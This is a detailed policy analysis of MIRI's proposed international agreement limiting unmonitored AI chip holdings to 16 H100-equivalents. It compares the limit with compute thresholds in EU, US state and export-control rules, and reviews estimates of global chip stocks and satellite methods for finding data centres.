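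Enforcing a ban on research is harder than counting chips. The proposed agreement would rely on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of that many people. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues accept that work on an alternative paradigm might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

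American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI research would be a harder case, since much of the knowledge is already public.

Improvements in training data are another gap in the research controls. Epoch AI thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples generated by other models. MIRI says the controls would limit improvements in data "to some extent". If data is the main cause, the chip limit would still become less effective under a ban aimed at algorithms, but more slowly.

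### The separate limit on post-training

The limit for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because post-training can begin with a model that is already powerful. Any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training, including further training of openly released models, which governments can't recall.

The chip limit is much less effective against illegal post-training. Sixteen H100s would take two years to exceed the limit on training from scratch, but only 73 days to exceed the limit on post-training. Eight would take under five months. For illegal post-training to take two years as well, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to be 1.6 H100s.

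The largest models are harder to modify on such hardware because its memory is limited. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total. A trillion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter would fill 1,000 GB, leaving little room for the working data that training requires. Smaller open models would fit easily.

### What has changed since mid-2025

The treaty's numbers date from the middle of 2025, and frontier training has become harder to describe with a single FLOP total. MIRI counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, of which GPT-4 was the first. Since then, developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Epoch AI observes that models improved during a year when training computation grew little. It also estimates that early reasoning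 models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

The thresholds in both treaty texts cover reinforcement learning, which counts as training, but not inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that developers could undermine training thresholds by using more computation when a model runs. A model trained within the legal limit might then perform like a much larger one.

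In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), written during a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument on public benchmark results. Extra inference improved scores, but with diminishing returns, and models with more training did better at every inference budget. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (the word fragments in which models write) to score 70 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300, roughly a fourteenth as many. Extra inference can therefore replace only some training. The data were sparse, and the study didn't cover methods that generate many answers and select the best.

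Ruiloba Portilla was more worried about a second route, in which developers use long, expensive inference to produce good training examples, train a new model of similar size on them, and repeat the process with the improved model. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a median of 73-fold a year, which makes such examples much cheaper to produce. Public data can't show whether any company has made this loop work. The treaty texts define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, without mentioning the computation used to create the data beforehand. Inspectors would see the data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but the computation total they check might leave out much of what was used to create that data.

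AI that does AI research would be the most serious change for the chip limit. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. In July 2026, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying those companies were close to fully automating AI research. If the signatories are right, the proposal's permission to keep running existing models becomes a weakness, because those models could find the more efficient algorithms that the research ban is meant to prevent. Governments would then have to control inference too.

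Experts disagree about how much automated researchers would speed up progress. Epoch AI's author expects that a shortage of computation would hold them back, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, but still sees about a 15 percent chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a single year. After such a gain, no limit on the number of chips would help, because one consumer PC could do the work of thousands of H100s.

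The calculation also leaves out training spread over many small sites, which would increase the number of chips in the formula. Both texts count networked chips as one cluster and restrict research into distributed training. Protection against this kind of training then depends on whether inspectors can detect that the chips are connected.

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that MIRI's proposed agreement would probably be sufficient "if implemented soon", but that verification could become more expensive or even impossible if AI continued to advance. MIRI assumed that the agreement would take effect one to two years later. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run at the Strict Threshold after two years would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, it would match a 2025 run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as large as the largest that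 year, and the margin that made the original limit look safe would be almost gone before inspections began.

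## Chip limits compared with compute thresholds in existing law

Several governments already regulate AI developers based on how much computation they use in a training run. MIRI's proposal also sets thresholds for training runs, but unlike these laws, it limits how many chips an owner may keep unmonitored.

A training threshold is based on the number of operations in a training run. The developer adds these up and reports the total, and a regulator who doubts the figure must reconstruct it from logs, rental invoices and electricity bills. Under a limit on chip holdings, an inspector can count the hardware before any training begins.

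The two rules also apply to different people. A start-up could rent 5,000 H100s for about eight months and train a model with 10^26 FLOP without owning any chips. A weather service that runs forecasts on 200 H100s has more than 12 times the hardware that MIRI would leave unmonitored, even though it trains no large language model.

### What happens above a training threshold

| Law or proposal | What it covers | What crossing the line triggers |
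|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models above 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports within 15 days, plus a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
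| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Models above 10^26 FLOP from developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems above 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and mitigation, and a system for handling safety incidents |
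| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill, as revised) | Advanced AI models | Evaluation under a new federal regulator, with government power to block dangerous models |
| MIRI's proposal | Training above 10^22 FLOP | Advance reporting and monitoring |
| MIRI's proposal | Training above 10^24 FLOP | A ban |

The EU's lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 and is only indicative. A model trained solely to play chess with more compute than that, for example, would not count as general-purpose. The higher figure, in Article 51 of the Act, creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, which can be before training ends.

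None of these laws bans training above a given amount of computation. The EU can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that power covers the model's availability on the European market, not its training. The Act's outright bans cover uses such as social scoring, regardless of model size. New York's legislature came somewhat closer in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition applied to deployment rather than training, and later amendments removed it.

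Congress has not passed a comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The proposals have become stricter. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that leaves stronger state laws in place.

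*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, a draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but a developer could finish training the model before applying. The bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, rely on evaluating individual models, whereas MIRI would forbid a large training run regardless of what an evaluation might find.

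The EU sets its systemic-risk threshold at ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold, and California, New York and South Korea set theirs at 100 times MIRI's. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take 20 years to reach the EU's threshold and 200 years to reach California's, so no existing training threshold gives regulators a reason to monitor a cluster that small.

MIRI could still adopt the definition of training compute in a recital of the EU's AI Act, which includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The treaty texts do not mention this computation. Counting it would close part of the gap in the thresholds created by long, compute-intensive inference.

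### The reporting test in Executive Order 14110

The closest American precedent for a chip register is one paragraph of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power. The requirement applied whether or not they trained models.

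Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At 990 trillion operations per second for each H100, that peak equals about 101,000 H100-equivalents, or 6,300 times MIRI's limit.

The conversion assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the order did not name a precision, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out soon after the signing. In 8-bit operations, about 50,500 H100s would have met the threshold. MIRI's texts use TPP, which avoids most of this ambiguity.

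A cluster at the order's threshold for clusters, running at half its peak, would take 23 days to complete 10^26 FLOP, the order's reporting threshold for models. The cluster test therefore applied to owners who could cross the model threshold within weeks. The same cluster would pass MIRI's Strict Threshold in under six hours.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but excluded sparsity from the calculation, raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Owners would have had to notify BIS every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months, and answer its questions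 within 30 days.

This timetable is close to MIRI's, which has governments update their registers every 90 days, but MIRI's registers would cover many more owners. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the survey. It certified that small organisations would not be significantly affected. A limit of 16 H100s would bring in university departments and small companies, so a government could not certify the same about MIRI's register.

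The approach had critics even when it applied to only a handful of large firms. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about the industries that national defence depends on. The president can require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect "premises or property". But the Act makes the information confidential unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. MIRI's November agreement would send every register to both Washington and Beijing, so Congress would probably have to change that provision.

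The rule never took effect, so no one learned whether its cluster test worked. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order on "harmful" executive actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation.

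It left little practical evidence. In January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, large models. The survey is useful evidence that a government can question a few well-known firms, but BIS chose the recipients itself, whereas MIRI's register would depend on chip owners whom no agency had identified.

### The caps in the AI Diffusion rule

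BIS went further in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, which limited how many chips countries and companies could import. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced the strictest. All other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, were in the middle tier, and their chip imports were capped.

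Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million, or double that if it gave the United States certain assurances. Companies that BIS had approved as "validated end users" received their own allocations, which did not count against the country's cap. For one category of these companies, MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* lists a cumulative allowance in each country that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027.

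BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) exempted small orders from licensing, allowing a buyer outside the embargoed countries to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. This table converts the hardware rules, including a November 2026 rule described below, into H100-equivalents.

| Rule | Quantity | H100-equivalents | Multiple of MIRI's 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster to report | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 6,300 |
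| Diffusion rule, one country | 790 million TPP | 49,900 | 3,100 |
| Diffusion rule, one country with assurances | 1,580 million TPP | 99,700 | 6,200 |
| Diffusion rule, one approved company in one country by 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 319,700 | 20,000 |
| Diffusion rule, small orders in one year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 106 |
| November 2026 rule, computing for certain foreign customers | 12 million TPP | 758 | 47 |
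| MIRI's limit | 253,440 TPP | 16 | 1 |

The country caps have a different purpose from MIRI's limit, although they look like the strongest precedent. They restricted how much computing power a country could acquire from abroad. MIRI's texts set no national maximum for members and allow a single monitored site to hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

The small-order exemption is more similar to MIRI's limit, because it set the quantity a buyer could have without asking permission. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described that quantity as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half speed, as before, 1,700 H100s would need just under two years to complete 10^26 FLOP, and 16 would need two years to complete 10^24. Whether or not BIS did this calculation, the exemption protects against a run of 10^26 FLOP almost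 as well as MIRI's limit protects against a run one hundredth the size. The gap between 1,700 chips and 16 therefore comes almost entirely from a disagreement about how large a training run must be to be dangerous.

The exemption also had a workable record system. The buyer certified that it had not exceeded the yearly limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days of shipment. Sellers had to give advance notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100-equivalents. Because both parties reported the same transaction, a false statement by either was easier to catch.

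BIS counted the chips a firm bought each year, so a firm could receive 1,700 H100s annually and have 5,100 after three years. It added up everything that went to the same ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. MIRI's definition ignores ownership. A company that bought 12 H100s for each of 100 unconnected offices in one year would have used most of its allowance under the export rule but would have no covered cluster under MIRI's definition.

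The national allocations had a similar gap because they counted exports only from 1 January 2025, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A government would have needed another source to find out how many chips were already in the country.

Large buyers could exceed the ordinary caps if their data centres were approved as meeting standards for cybersecurity, supply chains and staff vetting. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that the most trusted companies also had to place no more than 7 percent of their deployment in any one middle-tier country. MIRI's proposal would similarly let owners have more chips if they accepted more supervision, but it would supervise what the chips compute.

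### Why the caps ended, and what replaced them

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

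*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued against the caps in more detail. It said the caps would give middle-tier countries a reason to adopt open-source AI, whose most prolific contributor is China, and that these countries might help build an alternative to American technology. It also argued that defenders of the rule understated the harm to countries such as Malaysia, which had been on course to become a major data-centre location.

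The China argument is much weaker against MIRI's proposal, which would make China a founding member and forbid new frontier models everywhere. The complaint from Malaysia or India would still apply, because both countries would be accepting limits designed by two larger powers, which would also have vetoes under the November agreement.

Quantity limits remained a political issue after May 2025. A draft export rule that leaked in early 2026 had tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Buyers of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department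 confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The department withdrew the draft in March.

Eight months later, in November 2026, the department adopted a much lower threshold. Its rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close a loophole that let these companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

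The BIS threshold is 758 H100-equivalents, in either a single data centre or several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. BIS therefore has to judge how closely connected sites must be to count as one, a question MIRI's proposal tries to answer with a figure of 25 gigabits per second. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

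The rule also applies to hardware already installed. Data centres that were providing this much computing power before publication have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule shows that an American administration hostile to the Diffusion rule was still willing to regulate clusters of a few hundred chips, provided the concern was China, but this is weak evidence of support for a limit on American owners.

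### The arguments about compute thresholds

Scher and colleagues cite the debate over whether FLOP thresholds are appropriate but do not discuss it in full. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with a model's abilities and risks, and that regulators can quantify it and outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts small developers.

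Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as an initial filter. Models above a threshold should get further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and the results should determine what the developer must do. They warn against basing that decision on compute alone. EU law and American state laws broadly follow this advice. MIRI's Strict Threshold does not, since crossing it triggers a ban unless the agency grants an exception.

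The disagreement is about the second step. Heim and Koessler's filter works if evaluators can tell dangerous models from safe ones, but MIRI's staff do not believe anyone can yet do this reliably for models approaching superintelligence. Someone who trusts evaluations has little reason to accept an automatic ban at 10^24 FLOP.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds of the time were shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Smaller models often overtake larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, released in 2024, beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model of 2023 on common benchmarks.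 Training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the Llama model and about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. MIRI's threshold would therefore have banned Falcon but allowed the Llama model under monitoring.

Hooker proposed thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning reached a related conclusion in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold would cover a growing number of developers, while a threshold defined relative to the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number each year.

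For ordinary regulation, this creates pressure to raise the threshold to keep the workload manageable. Under MIRI's proposal, the threshold must instead be lowered if algorithms improve, to keep the same abilities out of reach. A threshold that rises with the largest training run would defeat the proposal's purpose.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan questioned whether regulation should focus on models at all. They would regulate large developers based on a measure such as their spending on AI research, because a company's risky activities extend beyond any single model. California and New York have partly adopted this approach by adding a revenue test.

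### Which objections also apply to a limit on holdings

Hooker's central objection applies in full to the 16-chip limit, because MIRI derived it from a training threshold and any error in that threshold carries over to the limit. Limiting holdings also adds some uncertainty, since the number of chips indicates only what an owner could do, not what the owner is doing.

The objection that training thresholds miss inference applies less to a limit on chips, because inference needs the same hardware. Sixteen H100s can run a capable open model, but not thousands of copies of the largest ones. This advantage disappears inside monitored data centres, where MIRI would allow inference on existing models at any scale.

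Counting chips also avoids disputes over what to include in a training compute total, such as failed runs, synthetic data or later training by another company. An inspector with a list of chip models only has to add up the chips. Disputes would instead arise over other questions, including whether a gaming card is an AI chip and whether two server rooms form one cluster.

A developer can evade a training threshold by understating the total compute or splitting a run into parts, and an owner can evade a holdings limit by hiding chips or spreading them over several sites. Hidden chips remain as physical evidence, whereas a finished run may leave only records that the developer controls. The holdings limit also misses customers who rent chips, since they hold none. MIRI needs training thresholds and monitoring at the data centre to cover them.

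The limit on holdings does worst at sparing small organisations, which is one of Heim and Koessler's main reasons for favouring compute thresholds. Training with 10^26 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and few organisations attempt it. Far more can afford 16 H100s, and many owners of such clusters use them for medicine, physics or running other people's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would not cover most of these owners. MIRI's limit does because it is meant to stop an unknown group from training in secret, and revenue or research budgets would not reveal such a group.

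### What a legislature would have to add

To implement the proposal, a legislature would have to do more than lower a threshold in an existing law. If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, more developers would have to assess risks and report incidents, but they could still train. The legislature would need to make training above 10^24 FLOP an offence and require permission for runs from 10^22 FLOP up to that limit. It would also need to place duties on hardware owners who don't develop models, which none of the training laws does.

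Executive Order 14110 offers a usable starting point for the register. To turn its cluster test into MIRI's, drafters would have to:

- reduce the capacity from 10^20 to about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, measured at 16 bits;
- reduce the network speed from 100 to 25 gigabits per second, and add up all the links between machines;
- count chips in the same place even if nothing connects them;
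- require serial numbers and networking equipment as well as location and total capacity.

Export law governs chips that leave the United States or move between and within other countries, so it gives BIS no general power to limit the chips an American company holds at home. The Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying the location of exported chips, also leaves those domestic chips out. Identity checks on cloud customers, which the 2023 order also proposed, would let a government identify who rents computing power but not who owns unreported hardware.

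Congress would therefore need to pass a law that gives officials the power to order owners to move chips, to approve later transfers and to supervise the chips' destruction, and that sets rules on compensation. The inspection power in the Defense Production Act exists to gather information for the president. The government would need new authority to station Chinese or international inspectors in a private American data centre and let them order its operator to switch off chips.

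A statute would also last longer than either American precedent. One president created the cluster test and the Diffusion rule by executive action, and his successor abandoned both within four months of taking office. A country could enact the register on its own, before any treaty, because an owner's duty to report 16 chips does not depend on what other governments do. A ban on training is harder for one country to justify alone, because developers elsewhere could continue training.

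## Estimates of how many AI chips exist and where they are

A government that orders owners to report their chips needs an independent estimate to check the reports against. Epoch AI has the fullest public estimates, based on company accounts, customs records and satellite images. These sources are good for estimating the world's total and finding the largest sites, but they reveal very little about clusters near the proposal's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

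### Counting chips from company accounts

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. For NVIDIA, the largest seller, Epoch starts with the quarterly revenue the company reports from AI computing hardware, which totaled $111 billion for February to October 2025. Epoch splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using NVIDIA's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

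NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next one, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. Huang's figures are only a partly independent check on the model, because Epoch had adjusted some of its H100 prices in light of his statement.

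Estimates for makers other than NVIDIA are less certain. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which arranges their production, and divides that by a price per chip estimated from the cost of the parts. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates. In the quarterly data from Epoch's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the 90 percent range for NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 is 676,000 to 930,000, while the range for one TPU model is proportionally wider, at 216,000 to 535,000.

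Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready to install, some of which may not yet have a building to go in. It doesn't subtract retired chips, though they make little difference to the total at the current rate of growth. It also leaves out gaming cards, which the November agreement could cover.

Epoch counts the H200 together with the H100 because they are about equally fast, but an H200 has 141 GB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB. The November agreement's memory cap therefore allows 16 H100s but only nine H200s, so combined sales figures can't show how many owners would be over the limit.

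### The total and how fast it grows

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Google owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026. This extrapolation from published figures could be off by several million.

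New capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026). Their combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents is a tenth of the estimated world total at the end of 2025.

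Fast growth makes chips easier to register in one way, because most owners would have recent invoices and delivery notes. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the past 12 months make up 60 percent of it, and chips sold in the past two years make up 84 percent. But a government that waited a year would have to register 2.5 times as much capacity.

### Which countries and companies have the chips

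According to Epoch's import database, which combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two founding powers of the November agreement would therefore have about four-fifths of the world's capacity on their own territory. For the rest, they would depend on other governments' registers and their own intelligence. Customs records show which country a shipment entered but not which building it went to.

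Epoch's estimate of ownership gives China a smaller share. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's capacity, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rented abroad. The two estimates cover different periods and measure different things, so the gap between them is not a measure of how many chips are missing.

Public knowledge of China's computing infrastructure is poor in other ways too. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds, partly because information is hard to obtain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ 15-fold. They counted over 24 gigawatts at more than 1,000 facilities, using data that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to clients. That total includes data centres of all kinds, so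 it can't be converted into a number of AI chips.

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An article on longform.social cites Epoch figures of just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. With Google's 5 million, these add up to about 14 million, which is consistent with 71 percent of a world total of 20 million.

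The split between companies is less certain than the total. NVIDIA has disclosed only that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half between them.

An agency could therefore register most of the world's capacity by writing to five companies. About a quarter belongs to owners outside both this group and China. Some of these owners are well known, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's capacity to a category called "Other". A register of owners alone would also largely omit OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, because they rent nearly all the chips they use.

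### A few large clusters and many small ones

Inspectors would have to find individual clusters, and company totals don't show how many there are. The main public source on the number of clusters is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which covers about 500 systems built since 2019. According to *Epoch AI*, a news brief by Tech Jacks Solutions, the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the combined performance of the world's GPU clusters. It includes only large systems with published information, so it leaves out secret sites and ordinary server rooms.

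Scher and colleagues fit a Pareto curve to these data. In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters larger than a given size x is proportional to x^−α. The exponent α determines how quickly clusters become rarer as they get bigger. If α is 1, for example, there are ten times as many clusters with 1,000 to 10,000 chips as with 10,000 to 100,000, and both groups contain the same number of chips in total.

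The next table uses an exponent of 1 and a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, in clusters of 16 to 1 million. It illustrates the shape of the curve and is not a measurement.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Number of clusters | Share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 16 | 21% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 160 | 21% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,600 | 21% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 16,000 | 21% |
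| 16 to 100 | 95,000 | 17% |

Authorities in this example could register 63 percent of the capacity by finding about 1,800 clusters, but they would still have more than 110,000 clusters to find. Scher and colleagues also conclude from their own fit that governments could register most chips quickly but not most clusters.

The conclusion about large sites is fairly safe, because the hyperscalers' share of the total independently supports it. The estimate for small sites is much less certain. The curve was fitted to publicised supercomputers, so it is weak evidence of how many universities, hospitals and start-ups own three or four servers, and no public data set counts them.

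### Finding a site by its power and heat

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, because it also powers the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. That makes about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. The following table combines this figure with what MIRI's staff expect at each size.

| Number of H100s | Power of the chips | Power of the whole site | MIRI's view of finding it |
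|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 140 MW | Satellites and power lines reveal it |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 14 MW | Fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1.4 MW | Uncertain |
| 100 | 70 kW | 140 kW | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 11 kW | 22 kW | Inspectors probably couldn't do it reliably |

A site that draws 140 megawatts needs high-voltage lines and a substation. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so the operator must install rows of cooling towers or chillers, usually on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them.

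Putting the chips underground hides the building but not its energy supply. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker with its own diesel generators. These could probably power around 10,000 advanced chips, but a long training run would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need 20. Burying transmission lines is also possible, but it is expensive and the digging is hard to hide.

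None of this helps much with small clusters. A demand of 1.4 megawatts is normal for a factory or a hospital, and a fast charger for electric cars can draw more power than 16 H100s. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so the power needed for a given number of H100-equivalents is falling. To find clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips, governments would have to rely mainly on sales records, mandatory reports, challenge inspections and whistleblowers, all of which Scher and colleagues include in their plan.

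### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Outsiders can use commercial satellite images to estimate a large site's computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

Cottier and Bye first worked out which buildings contained AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because its buildings have few cooling towers, and AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average and so need more cooling. This left four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment.

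Analysts used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could use. The total for the four buildings was 286 megawatts. Local reports suggested that about 76 percent of the racks in the district were occupied, so Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* scales the capacity down accordingly.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were working. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured "ghosts" around the blades of several fans indicate that the fans were turning. Cars had also appeared outside one building. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were in operation, with 170 megawatts of computing equipment between them.

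Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out the number and type of chips, which can't be determined from power alone. They assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to around 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

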